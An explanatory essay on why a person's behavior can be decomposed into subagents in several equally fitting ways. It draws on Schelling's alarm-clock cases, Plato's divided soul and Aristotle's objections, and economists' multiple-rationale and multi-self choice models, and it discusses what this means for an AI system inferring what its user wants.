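# Non-uniqueness of decomposing a person's behavior into subagents

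## What it means to split one person's behavior into parts

A multi-part model explains one person's behavior as the joint result of several components, each with its own wants. The idea is at least as old as Plato, who divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and economists, therapists and AI researchers still use versions of it. In all of these versions, quite different sets of components can account for the same behavior. This is a problem because the answer to a question like "which part of this smoker wants to quit?" may then depend on the choice of model rather than on the smoker.

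At ten in the evening, someone sets an alarm for six, but when it rings they switch it off and go back to sleep. This behavior can be explained in several ways. Two selves may take turns, an evening self that wants to get up early and a morning self that wants to stay in bed, with whichever is awake deciding. Or two parts may always be present, a planning faculty that always favors getting up and an appetite for sleep that rises and falls, with the appetite stronger by six. Or there may be just one self, whose single preference changes with tiredness.

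The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of behavior for years. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) described people who put the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get out of bed to turn it off, and compared them, only as an analogy, to two selves in a contest for control. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) said that such people act as if two selves alternated in command, but declined to say whether they really contain two selves, two faculties, or two "value centers".

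### Terms and some numbers

A *part*, or subagent, is a component of a person that has its own preferences in a model. The *combining rule* determines how the parts jointly produce behavior. The evening and morning selves take turns; between the planner and the appetite, the stronger wins; in other models, the parts vote, bargain or pool their weighted preferences. A *decomposition* consists of the parts, their preferences and the combining rule. A *temporal split* divides a person into selves that exist at different times, such as the evening and morning selves, while a *faculty split* divides a person into parts that coexist, such as the planner and the appetite. A model with only one part, a single self, is also a decomposition.

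A person's *policy* specifies what they would do in every situation, including ones that never come up, such as six o'clock after nine hours' sleep or with a plane to catch. A decomposition is *compatible* with a behavior if it reproduces that behavior exactly.

Splitting a person into parts does not require treating each part as a person. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), describes a person in much the same way, as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns those goals into action. Kulveit adds that it only sometimes helps to treat the parts as agents. Sotala, another writer on alignment, allows for parts that are just different sets of beliefs, which a single system consults one at a time.

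In the alarm example, let *s* be how sleepy the person is when choosing, on a scale from 0 to 10, with *s* = 2 at ten in the evening and *s* = 8 at six on an ordinary morning. Getting up at six is worth a constant 5, and staying in bed is worth *s*. In the faculty split, the planner assigns 5 to getting up, the appetite assigns *s* to staying in bed, and the person chooses the option with the larger number. In the one-self account, the person prefers getting up whenever 5 − *s* is positive. In the temporal split, the evening self always prefers getting up and the morning self always prefers staying in bed, regardless of *s*. All these preferences are about what happens at six, no matter when the person is choosing.

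| Decomposition | Ten in the evening (*s* = 2) | Ordinary six o'clock (*s* = 8) | Six o'clock after an early night (*s* = 3) | At the ordinary six o'clock, does a part now present want to get up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening self and morning self | sets alarm | stays in bed | stays in bed | no |
| Planner and appetite | sets alarm | stays in bed | gets up | yes, the planner |
| One self, changing with tiredness | sets alarm | stays in bed | gets up | no |
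| Alert self (*s* below 5) and sleepy self (*s* of 5 or more) | sets alarm | stays in bed | gets up | no |

### Relabelling, temporary ties, permanent ties

Some differences between decompositions are only relabelling. Renaming the appetite "the body", or doubling both the planner's 5 and the appetite's *s*, changes neither the parts' preferences nor what the person does. Economists deal with this by convention. Lin's (2026) *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* sets the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1, because stretching or shifting a utility scale leaves the preference unchanged. But when the part with the larger number determines what the person does, rescaling only one part can change behavior. Doubling only the appetite's number raises it to 6 after the early night, which exceeds the planner's 5, so the person sleeps in. That is a new policy unless the combining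 rule changes to compensate.

Other rival decompositions fit everything observed so far but predict different behavior in a situation nobody has yet observed, so the tie between them is temporary. The evening and morning selves fit an ordinary night as well as the planner and appetite do. The two decompositions make different predictions about what happens after an early night, so observing a single well-rested morning would distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example of evidence that falls short in this way. If someone has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, they can't have bought six oranges, but several combinations remain possible until someone looks in the bag.

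A believer in successive selves can still repair the account after the well-rested morning by dividing the selves by sleepiness instead of by the clock, as in the last row of the table. The new pair then gets up exactly when the planner and appetite do, and when the single self does, so all three decompositions share one policy. No alarm, bribe or early night that changes behavior only through *s* will ever distinguish them, even though they differ in who wants what at six. The encyclopedia's counterpart from physics is Bas van Fraassen's example of two versions of Newton's theory, which make identical predictions about everything observable although the whole universe is at rest in one and drifting at a constant speed in the other.

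Economists have a version for people whose choices vary from day to day. In a random utility model a person's preference changes with some hidden state, so that the moods are the parts and chance is the combining rule. Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that different mixtures of preferences can yield the same choice frequencies. Here is an example of the kind, with four ways to spend a free morning:

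- On half of all days the person ranks them run, swim, read, nap, and on the other half swim, run, nap, read.
- Now exchange the endings. On half of all days the ranking is run, swim, nap, read, and on the other half swim, run, read, nap.

The two mixtures give the same choice frequencies whatever options are available. When running and swimming are both available, the person chooses each half the time. When only one of them is available, the person always chooses it. When neither is, the person reads half the time and naps the other half. But when in the mood that favors running, the person prefers reading to napping in the first mixture and napping to reading in the second. Economists call the pairing *unidentifiable* because the data are compatible with more than one answer. A richer record can sometimes help, and Lin cites work from 2026 that recovers the mixture from whole paths of binary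 choices.

Restricting what the parts can be like can also make the decomposition unique. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that when the options are lotteries, and every mood values a lottery by the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, choice frequencies completely determine the mixture. Lin extends the result to moods that also dislike disappointment. Under a related theory, in which each prize carries a weight that distorts its probability, the mixture is unique with three prizes but not with four. Why uniqueness fails with four is not well understood, and Lin leaves open what produces uniqueness in general.

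*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) contains a similar proof for a model that can describe two selves. One self always takes its favorite option, and the other picks at random, favoring options with higher weights. The person's choices uniquely determine the first self's ranking, the second self's weights and the relative importance of the two. This shows that non-uniqueness is not inevitable, but the theorem compares only models of this form, so it does not address whether the person has three parts, or one.

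### Serving the part that really wants it

Permanent ties between decompositions don't matter to someone who only wants to predict when this person gets up, but they do matter to someone who wants to help. Suppose a friend promised at ten at night to drag the sleeper out of bed at six. If the sleeper is made up of a planner and an appetite, part of the sleeper still wants to get up at six, and the friend is helping that part. If the sleeper is a single self, that self no longer wants to get up, and the friend is enforcing a preference that has lapsed. The friend could not find out which description is right by watching the sleeper for another thirty years.

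Schelling also described the sleeper as the usual person with something missing, someone who cannot yet picture what being late will be like. This description makes it easy to side with the evening self. Schelling distrusted this ease, remarking that he wrote only when awake, so nobody spoke for the self who might prefer bed.

His harder cases are medical. He imagined a patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die and by midday is relieved that nobody took the plea seriously. When he described such conflicts to people as two equal and opposite desires, they sided with the desire to live. But he found that their answers depended on the description. The same patient might have a settled preference for death and a horror of dying, like Captain Ahab, whose shipmates hold him down while the blacksmith burns his wound closed to save him. In that case the onlookers side against the terror. The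 patient says and does the same things under both descriptions, but the two descriptions would lead a doctor who means to honor the patient's real wish to opposite decisions.

Lawyers and legislators also have to choose whether to distinguish between a person's selves. Schelling wrote in 1982 that American law mostly did not. Nobody could make a legally binding promise to himself, and a guest at a weight-loss resort could not bind the management to keep him there after he asked to leave. But Schelling described some practices as taking sides between selves. A surgeon might sedate a patient who would otherwise call off the operation halfway through, and the ban on assisting suicide favored the self that wanted to live.

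*The self-unalignment problem* sets out several things an AI system could take "what the person wants" to mean: the output of the combining rule, what each part wants, or the output of a better rule, one that leaves no way to please one part more without pleasing another less. An assistant that runs the alarm clock has to choose one of these. If it follows the combining rule's output at six, it lets the person sleep. If it follows the parts, it first needs a list of them, which can't be read off the person's behavior. Asking the person can affect the answer, since, as Kulveit warns in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), well-chosen questions can give a voice to different parts. And by an impossibility theorem on inferring wants, even knowing the person's complete policy would not reveal which acts were mistakes.

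A skeptic may say that a permanent tie is only a difference in labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a procedure philosophers of science use in such cases, which is to treat whatever the rivals disagree about as surplus and look for a formulation that keeps only what they share. Such a formulation is not guaranteed to exist, but for the alarm it does, and it is just the policy that this person gets up when *s* is below 5. However, we can't tell from the policy alone whom the friend is helping. Doctors and judges who speak of a person's real wishes would therefore have to give up something they use, whereas physicists don't need the speed of the whole universe.

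The tie between decompositions is also permanent only if behavior is the only evidence. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected to similar claims in physics on the grounds that new instruments change what people can observe. Likewise, evidence from the brain might in principle favor one decomposition over another.

### How literally to take the parts

People who work with these models disagree widely about whether the parts exist. Economists tend not to worry about the question. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) explains a person's selections as the options that more than a fixed share of inner voters endorse, and describes those voters as possibly fictitious. Schelling noticed that two colleagues, Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis, saw a referee above a person's rival selves, where he saw none. He was not sure whether he and they perceived different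 things or only used different methods.

The parts matter more to therapists because they guide treatment. In Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, protective parts keep painful memories out of mind, and therapists trace a protective part back to the memory it guards. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, set out to propose a mechanism for this picture after first thinking it sounded fake. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes acting against one's own judgment as a disagreement among subagents. These subsystems of the brain submit bids for control of the body, and a sufficiently dominant bid prevails. This is similar to the planner and the appetite with their numbers. The same essay quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who stayed awake working on a problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. Minsky's explanation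 was that Work had used Anger to hold off Sleep, which involves three parts, while the alarm clock example needed two.

Many people think a single mind is poorly modeled as several agents. A commenter on a 2024 dialogue by Kulveit about agents composed of other agents argued that one can model a person that way, but that the model isn't very useful. The commenter said that the mind has components with different abilities and tendencies, but that they are not much like agents, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. In philosophy, *Personhood and the "multiple self" view* argues that David Velleman's theory of several selves is ambiguous and arbitrary. The philosopher Luke Roelofs takes a middle position in *You are both one self and many selves*, arguing that a person can have several personas in conflict within a single mind.

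The alarm clock example partly supports the objectors, since one self is enough to reproduce the policy. But this account is less simple than it looks, because it needs a preference that changes with sleepiness. Schelling considered a well-known version of the one-self account, in which a person merely discounts the future at a shifting rate. He found that to cover someone who ignores tomorrow's remorse, the rate would have to be 100 percent per hour, or per minute, which quantifies the lapse without explaining it.

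Sotala's *Sequence introduction* calls the idea of a person as a single agent a leaky abstraction, a simplification that works until the details it hides start to affect behavior. *Multi-agent predictive minds* says that treating people as unified is often good enough, but suggests where it fails: people trade stock for money fairly consistently, but trade money, free time and friendship against one another at very different rates in different situations.

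Kulveit's test is also usefulness. In the 2024 dialogue, a collective counts as an agent if it makes sense to predict its behavior by crediting it with beliefs and goals, an approach Kulveit takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This test can rule out a decomposition that predicts badly. But when several decompositions make the same predictions in every situation, it cannot show that one is *privileged*, meaning that there is a reason beyond the modeler's convenience to prefer it to all its compatible rivals. The single self is one of these decompositions, and it has no better claim than the others to be the starting point.

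## Plato's thirsty man and the number of parts in a soul

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato gives a reason to prefer one decomposition to its rivals. People sometimes want and reject the same thing at once, and he argues that nothing undivided could do that. His speaker, Socrates, has described a just city in which rulers, the soldiers who assist them, and the people who make goods and money each do their own work. Socrates expects to find the same three kinds of thing in the soul, which the Greeks believed makes a body alive as well as thinking and wanting. He asks whether people learn with one part of themselves, get angry with another and desire food and sex with a third, or do each of these with the whole soul. He calls the question hard and warns that only a longer inquiry would settle it properly.

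### How the argument reaches three

Socrates relies on a principle of opposites, under which the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect, and in relation to the same thing. If something seems to, it is more than one thing. The introductory textbook *Plato's Republic* gives the example of someone with one hand in hot water and the other in cold. The person seems both hot and cold, but each is true of a different hand.

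The argument then runs as follows:

1. Wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, like pulling and pushing.
2. Thirst is a desire for drink, and only for drink. It is not a desire for hot drink, or cold drink, or good drink.
3. Some people are thirsty and at the same time refuse to drink.
4. Something in them therefore pulls toward drink while something pushes it away, and by the principle these cannot be the same thing.
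5. So the soul has at least two parts. Reason calculates and forbids, while appetite hungers, thirsts and lusts.

The third part is spirit, the source of anger. Socrates' companion Glaucon first guesses that anger belongs with appetite. Socrates answers with a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed corpses at the place of execution. Leontius wanted to look at them, but the idea also disgusted him, and for a while he struggled with himself and covered his face. Then the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, called his eyes wretches and told them to take their fill of the fine sight. Socrates concludes that anger and appetite must be different, since a man can be angry at his own desire.

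Plato also uses tests other than the principle of opposites to distinguish parts of the soul. To separate anger from reason, Socrates mostly relies on cases where one exists without the other. Children are full of rage from birth but acquire reason late or never, and animals have spirit without reason. Only his last piece of evidence is a conflict, a line in which Homer's Odysseus strikes his chest and rebukes his own heart. In Book IX, Socrates distinguishes the parts by what they love: learning, honor, or the money that buys food, drink and sex.

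### Three conflicts and two parts

The principle on its own would not yield three parts. Suppose one person has all three conflicts: the thirsty man's, Leontius's, and that of Odysseus, who is furious with his disloyal maids but holds back. The principle forbids putting both sides of a conflict in the same part. It does not determine which attitudes from different conflicts belong together, so a soul with only two parts satisfies it as well as Plato's does:

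| Attitude | Plato's soul | A two-part soul |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst | appetite | impulse |
| Refusal to drink | reason | restraint |
| Leontius's wish to look | appetite | impulse |
| Leontius's anger at that wish | spirit | restraint |
| Odysseus's anger at the maids | spirit | impulse |
| Odysseus's self-control | reason | restraint |

There are four ways to distribute these six attitudes over two parts without breaking the principle. Three parts become necessary only if thirst belongs with the wish to look, the refusal to drink belongs with Odysseus's self-control, and the two cases of anger belong together. If any one of these groupings is dropped, two parts are enough. A Platonist can fairly object that it is odd to split anger between impulse and restraint, but that objection relies on a view about what kind of thing anger is, which Plato held before he looked at any conflicts.

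Some critics have suspected that Plato decided on three parts of the soul before he argued for them, because his city had three classes. In a dissertation on Plato's psychology, Rothschild quotes an older verdict that the middle part, spirit, seems invented "to suit some foregone conclusion", though more recent scholars take spirit much more seriously.

Plato leaves room for more than three parts. Later in Book IV, he compares the parts of a just person to the low, high and middle notes of a scale, and allows for others in between. *Departed Souls?*, a paper on the soul's fate after death, points out that these three notes define the scale, which suggests that the three parts are special even if there are more. The scholar Jennifer Whiting thinks Plato allowed the number to differ from person to person.

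### Too many parts

If conflict divides the soul into parts, it may produce far too many of them. Duncombe's *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument* gives the standard example. Tantalus is cold and wants a hot drink, but he dislikes sweet drinks, and the only drink available is both hot and sweet. His appetite is both drawn to the drink and repelled by it, so appetite itself should have two parts. With enough varieties of drink, the division could go on forever.

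Some scholars avoid this by counting only certain kinds of conflict. On one proposal, a new part requires an aversion to one's own desire, like Leontius's, and on another it requires a disagreement about what is best. Duncombe thinks step 2 makes both restrictions unnecessary. If thirst is a desire for drink as such, only an aversion to drink as such opposes it. A thirsty person who rejects a sweet drink isn't averse to drink as such, so the rejection doesn't oppose the thirst or imply a new part.

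This works for Tantalus, but not for a seasick passenger who is hungry but revolted by all food. Hunger and nausea both concern food as such, and both seem to belong to appetite, so appetite would still split. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, concedes that every interpretation requires further splitting in some cases. Plato himself describes this sort of conflict in a miser who suppresses his expensive desires because he fears for his property. Socrates calls the miser "in a way" double but does not give him a fourth part.

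Plato's argument for dividing the soul could also divide reason. Someone offered work abroad may think carefully and be inclined both to accept and to decline. Socrates lists assent and dissent among the opposites, so this person's reason should have two parts. Reason could be kept whole by saying that the offer is attractive for its salary and unattractive for the distance from friends, but the same defense would leave the thirsty man's soul undivided, since drinking may attract him as relief and repel him as bad for his health.

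### Refusing a drink with an undivided soul

There are several ways to describe the thirsty man without dividing his soul. He may want a drink but reject this one, perhaps because he thinks it is poisoned. His desire and his refusal then have different objects, so the principle does not apply. Duncombe answers that some thirsty people reject drink as such. A patient under orders to take no fluids might be an example, but this reply saves the argument only by limiting it to such people, so it does not show that someone who merely distrusts a particular drink has a divided soul.

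The thirsty man may also waver, wanting to drink at one moment and refusing at the next. An onlooker sees an untouched cup in either case. Gabriela Carone reads Plato's accounts of weak will similarly. On her reading, a strong desire first changes the person's judgment about what is best, and the person then acts on that new judgment. Bobonich argues that this does not fit Leontius, who condemns his eyes even as he gives in. If Leontius's reason had changed sides while his anger had not, that alone would have proved reason and spirit distinct, and Socrates would not have needed to prove it afterward with children and animals. This is good evidence about what Plato meant, but it does not show that real people in Leontius's position never waver.

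Or the man may have both attitudes at once and weigh them. If relief from thirst is worth 4 to him and avoiding harm is worth 6, he refuses to drink but is still thirsty, because outweighing a desire does not remove it. Whether this counts as doing opposites depends on what a desire is. Socrates treats every desire as a kind of striving toward its object, so two contrary desires look like two hands on a bow, one pushing and the other pulling. If a desire is instead one of the considerations a person weighs, a single self can have any number of them.

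### Agents or aspects

A divided soul need not contain anything like separate agents. Socrates answers a possible objection to his principle with the example of a spinning top that stays in one spot. The top is at rest with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its circumference, but it is still one top. Christopher Shields infers that reason and appetite may be parts of the soul only in the loose sense of being aspects of it. Unlike a brick, which can exist without its wall, an aspect cannot exist without the thing it belongs to. The Louvre's being a museum, for example, cannot exist without the Louvre.

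*Departed Souls?* raises several objections to the view that the soul's parts are only aspects of it. The top's axis and rim can differ only because there is material between them, and Plato compares the soul to a city, whose classes consist of separate people. In Book X, Socrates also worries that something made of many parts cannot easily be immortal, which would be a strange worry if the parts were only aspects. Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, adds that Socrates had already sorted motives into three kinds before he asked whether those kinds have different sources, so the sorting alone cannot answer his question.

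Bobonich goes furthest toward treating the parts as agents. Socrates says that appetite loves money because money buys food, drink and sex, and Bobonich takes this to mean that appetite can work out how to get what it wants. He also describes an ex-smoker who devises an elaborate plan for getting cigarettes and feels drawn to the first step, while still judging it best not to smoke. Hendrik Lorenz, who denies that appetite can reason about means, thinks that memories of earlier trips to the shop are enough to guide it. Bobonich replies that such memories would not help a smoker who learns that the shop is about to close and that they can only get there in time by driving, which they have never done.

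But he assigns the plan to appetite because reason would otherwise have to split, which assumes that reason should stay whole. He also acknowledges the danger that an appetite with its own goal can have desires that conflict with that goal. An agent-like part is therefore hard to keep simple, and Plato himself pictures appetite as a beast with many heads.

### Aristotle's different division

Aristotle, Plato's student, says in Book III, chapter 9 of *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul, that the parts seem in a way to be infinitely many. He argues that if reason, spirit and appetite differ enough to be separate parts, other capacities have a stronger claim because they differ more. He lists nutrition, which even plants have; perception, which is hard to class as either rational or irrational; imagination; and desire. Plato's scheme divides desire among all three parts, since reason has wishes,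 spirit has passions and appetite has cravings. Aristotle calls this division absurd.

In chapter 10, Aristotle explains conflict without Plato's parts. A single capacity for desire moves an animal, and thought never moves it without desire. Creatures with a sense of time can still have opposing desires, because thinking about the future gives them a reason to hold back while they crave a pleasure at hand. On this account, the thirsty man has one capacity for desire but two desires, to drink now and to be healthy later. If a part must have preferences of its own, he has only one part that wants anything, even though he is conflicted and refuses to drink.

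Aristotle also asks what would hold a divided soul together. Finamore explains in *Aristotle's Criticisms of Plato's Tripartite Soul* that Aristotle denies the body does this, and argues that if some higher soul does, philosophers should have been studying that soul from the start. Aristotle also cites insects that go on living after being cut in half. Each half keeps all the powers of the whole, so the cut does not separate Plato's parts. This objection applies mainly to Plato's *Timaeus*, which puts reason in the head and the other two parts in the torso. The *Republic* does not depend on where the parts are.

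### A reply on Plato's behalf

Plato could answer that he was counting sources of motivation, each with its own goal, rather than capacities. Nutrition and perception have no such goals, so they do not add to the total. Desire can appear in all three parts because each part is supposed to want something. He could also say that conflict was only part of the case for three parts. Bobonich notes that the parts also explain why some people live for wisdom, others for honor and others for money, and what makes each kind of person good or bad. A division into impulse and restraint would not explain this nearly as well. But this defends the three parts by how much they explain, which is a different argument from the one about the thirsty man.

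Brown argues that the parts belong to one soul because of how they affect each other. When Socrates restates his principle, he says that the same thing cannot do opposites "by the same thing of itself", which allows one soul to do them by means of different parts. He also compares desires to a stream, in which water diverted into one channel is lost to the others. If a woman's love of honor grows, her own appetites weaken, but her neighbor's do not. Her reason also tends to adopt the view that honor matters most. Because of this pressure toward agreement, it makes sense to hold the whole person responsible for what any one part does. This account explains well how a soul can be both one and many, though Aristotle could describe the same regularities as changes within a single capacity for desire.

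The thirsty man who refuses to drink refutes the simple theory that he has a single desire, for drink, and acts on it. Even this depends on knowing that he is thirsty, since someone who isn't thirsty would also not drink. But we can't tell from his conflict whether he is divided into reason and appetite, divided into impulse and restraint, or has one capacity with two desires, because he could be thirsty and refuse to drink in all three cases. A lack of conflict would not show that he is undivided either. As Brown points out, Plato defines the virtues in terms of the three parts, so even people at peace with themselves must have all three parts. A perfectly temperate man, thirsty only when he ought to drink, would have the same parts as Leontius but would never have a conflict that revealed them.

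## A diner whose choice depends on the menu

Plato could find a conflict in the thirsty man only because he knew the man was thirsty, but economists have tried to count a person's parts from choices alone. Their standard example is a diner from *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In the usual retelling, the diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak. When frog's legs are also on the menu, the diner orders steak.

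In the original story, as retold in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009), the customer orders fish rather than steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions frog's legs and fried snails. The switch makes sense because only good restaurants serve those dishes, and this customer wants steak only from a kitchen that knows how to cook it.

No single ranking of the dishes fits both orders. Ordering chicken from the short menu requires chicken to rank above steak, and ordering steak from the long menu requires the reverse. A person's choices fit a single ranking exactly when they satisfy a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that whatever the person chooses from a menu, they also choose from any shorter menu that still includes it. The diner violates this by choosing steak from the three-dish menu but not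 from the two-dish menu, which also includes it.

### Five pairs of parts

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, proposed explaining such choices with several strict rankings. The rankings form a *rationalization by multiple rationales* if the person's choice from every menu is the best available dish according to at least one of them. If each ranking is a part, one part decides alone on each menu. The definition does not specify which part decides on which menu, so it leaves much of the combining rule open.

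Suppose the diner also takes chicken when the choice is chicken or frog's legs, and steak when it is steak or frog's legs. We then know the diner's choice from every possible menu of these three dishes. One ranking is not enough, but two are, and there are five pairs that work:

| Pair | One part's ranking | The other part's ranking | Does either part prefer frog's legs to chicken? | Does it work if the second part decides exactly when frog's legs are on the menu? |
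|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chicken, steak, frog's legs | steak, chicken, frog's legs | no | yes |
| 2 | chicken, frog's legs, steak | steak, frog's legs, chicken | yes | no |
| 3 | chicken, frog's legs, steak | steak, chicken, frog's legs | no | yes |
| 4 | chicken, steak, frog's legs | steak, frog's legs, chicken | yes | no |
| 5 | frog's legs, chicken, steak | steak, chicken, frog's legs | yes | yes |

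Pairs 1 and 2 both reproduce all four choices with the minimum number of parts, but only Pair 2 includes a part that prefers frog's legs to chicken. Suppose the kitchen runs out of steak after the diner orders it. A waiter who wants to please the part that ordered the steak should bring chicken if Pair 1 is right and frog's legs if Pair 2 is right. The waiter could avoid choosing between the pairs by serving chicken, which the diner would choose from the remaining dishes. Some economists similarly base judgments of welfare only on unambiguous choices.

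One reason to prefer Pair 1 is that a simple rule determines which part decides. One ranking applies when frog's legs are on the menu, and the other applies when they are not. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity is part of the appeal of their explanation. The same rule fails for Pair 2, because it would put the steak-loving part in charge when the choice is chicken or frog's legs, and that part would take the frog's legs. In Pair 2, the steak-loving part can decide only when steak and frog's legs are both available.

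But the simple rule also allows Pair 5, in which one part likes frog's legs best and is never in charge when they are available. This sounds contrived, but it is consistent with everything the diner orders from these menus.

Evidence from outside the menu could help. If frog's legs matter only as a sign of a good kitchen, a trustworthy review might convince the diner that a restaurant is bad even though it serves them. The part that usually decides in doubtful restaurants would then have to choose from a menu that includes frog's legs. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proves that a record of the context of each choice can reveal the exact rankings if each context always activates the same ranking, the person rarely slips, and the record is long enough. The first condition is a strong assumption for an observer who is unsure whether the diner has parts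 at all.

### One diner who learns something

The diner may also have only one part. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1993 that a menu can give the diner information, such as how good the kitchen is. If steak from a good kitchen and steak from a doubtful one count as different dishes, a single ranking explains every order, with good steak first, then chicken, then doubtful steak. The menu changes the diner's beliefs about the steak but not what the diner wants.

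A menu can also affect a choice without providing information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss Sen's example of a guest who takes a pear from a bowl with several pears and one apple, but would take an apple if there were two, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. Here too, one ranking is enough to explain both choices if "the last apple" counts as a different option from "an apple".

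This kind of redescription needs a limit. If a dish counted as a different option on every menu, no choice could contradict another, and a single self would explain any behavior. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether a person's choices are consistent without considering their motives. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say that an observer who knows the motives should include them in the description of the options, even if a few rankings would also explain the choices. They intend their method mainly for an observer who knows only the choices.

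### How many parts are enough?

With no limit on the number of parts, multiple rationales can explain any pattern of choices. Suppose the diner has one part per dish, and each part ranks its own dish first. Then whatever the diner orders from any menu, some part likes that dish best. An assistant that could invent parts this freely could present any action as serving some part of its user.

With *N* dishes, *N* − 1 parts are always enough. Let *b* be a dish that the diner does not order from the full menu. For each of the other dishes, create a part that ranks that dish first and *b* second.

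- If the diner orders a dish other than *b*, the part that ranks it first explains the order.
- If the diner orders *b*, the menu is not the full one, so some dish is missing. The part whose favorite is missing has *b* as its best available dish.

For our diner, *b* can be frog's legs, which gives Pair 2, or chicken, which gives Pair 5. The general recipe therefore never produces Pair 1, the pair closest to the story about the kitchen.

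Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost all possible behaviors need the full *N* − 1 parts when *N* is large. Suppose that 18 parts could explain someone's choices among twenty dishes. We can assume that the parts have different favorites, so at least two dishes, say trout and duck, are no part's favorite. We can label them so that at most nine parts prefer trout to duck. If a menu includes trout, duck and the favorites of those nine parts, the person can never order trout from it, because those parts would choose their own favorites and the others all prefer duck to trout. There are at least 512 such menus, and someone whose orders were arbitrary would almost certainly order trout from one of them. Their formula implies that fewer than 19 parts are enough to explain only some of the possible behaviors over twenty dishes, less than 0.2 percent of them.

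Since the model rules out no pattern of choices, the interesting quantity is how many rankings it needs. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* describes the minimum number of rankings as a "degree of rationality", with one ranking for a perfectly consistent person. But the minimum can be a poor guide to how a person actually thinks.

Consider people who always order the second-cheapest wine. Kalai and colleagues prove that always picking the second-best of *N* options takes log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up, and the same holds for the second-cheapest. Four wines need two rankings, and a thousand wines need ten. For wines at $10, $20, $30 and $40, these two rankings explain every order:

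- $20, $10, $40, $30
- $30, $40, $10, $20

Few people would recognize these as the drinker's motives. A more natural explanation is that the drinker wants to save money but thinks the cheapest bottle on any list is undrinkable. The paper describes its minimal explanation as quite far from the intuitive one here.

The number of subagents also depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose someone always votes for the middle candidate on a left-right scale. If a single ranking decides each vote, explaining their choices among 100 candidates would take between 41 and 91 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter trying to balance two opposed rationales may be a better explanation. Changing the rule from "one part decides" to "the parts compromise" might therefore reduce the number of parts from dozens to two.

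Conversely, behavior described with two motives may need only one ranking. A person might pick the most moral option if it meets a minimum moral standard, and otherwise pick whatever is best for themselves. A single ranking can produce these choices, even though they sound like a conscience and a selfish part taking turns. It puts all the options that meet the standard first, from most to least moral, and then all the others, from most to least advantageous to the person. If the person instead abandons morality whenever the most moral option would require too much personal sacrifice, one ranking is typically not enough.

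### When the combining rule is known

Multiple rationales are flexible partly because nothing determines which part decides. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that the flexibility remains even if a researcher knows the exact rule for combining the selves' preferences. Unless something limits the number of selves, there are typically no testable implications, because with enough selves the rule can reproduce whatever the person does.

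Some rules for combining the selves' scores can't explain the diner's choices, however many selves there are. For example, if each self gives every dish a fixed score and the person orders the dish with the highest total, the totals form a single ranking that doesn't change with the menu. The working-paper version, Ambrus and Rozen (2008), *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, describes its models as ones in which the way the selves' scores combine depends on the menu.

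One such rule lets the part with more at stake decide, where a part's stake is the gap between its best and worst dish on the menu. Suppose one part scores chicken 2, steak 0 and frog's legs −1, and the other scores steak 1, chicken 0 and frog's legs −5. When the menu has only chicken and steak, the stakes are 2 and 1, so the first part decides and the diner orders chicken. Adding frog's legs changes the stakes to 3 and 6, so the second part decides and the diner orders steak. The rule also matches the diner's choices from the other two menus.

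Raising the first part's score for frog's legs from −1 to 3 makes them its favorite dish, but the diner still makes all the same choices. So even if we knew this combining rule, we could not tell from the diner's choices whether a part of the diner prefers frog's legs to chicken.

Ambrus and Rozen also bound how many selves a researcher might need. They measure how irrational someone's choices are by counting violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they call "mistakes". Under an additional technical condition, scale invariance, five selves per mistake are enough, apart from special cases. If the diner's one reversal counts as one mistake, five selves would suffice, though two were enough in the example above. The bound grows in proportion to the number of mistakes, so a researcher who may add selves with every new inconsistency never has to give up the theory.

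### Finding the smallest set

An observer could accept only the smallest set of parts that fits, but finding it can be very hard. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that the problem is NP-complete when the record may cover any collection of menus. This means that a proposed set of rankings is easy to check, but no known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, proves that even deciding whether two rankings are enough is NP-complete, although checking whether one is enough is easy.

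If the record includes exactly one choice from every possible menu, the search is much faster relative to the size of the record. Apesteguia and Ballester show that trying every combination of rankings then takes only somewhat longer than methods that computer scientists consider efficient. But as Demuynck points out, even fifteen options require more than 32,000 menus, which is too many choices to collect from one diner.

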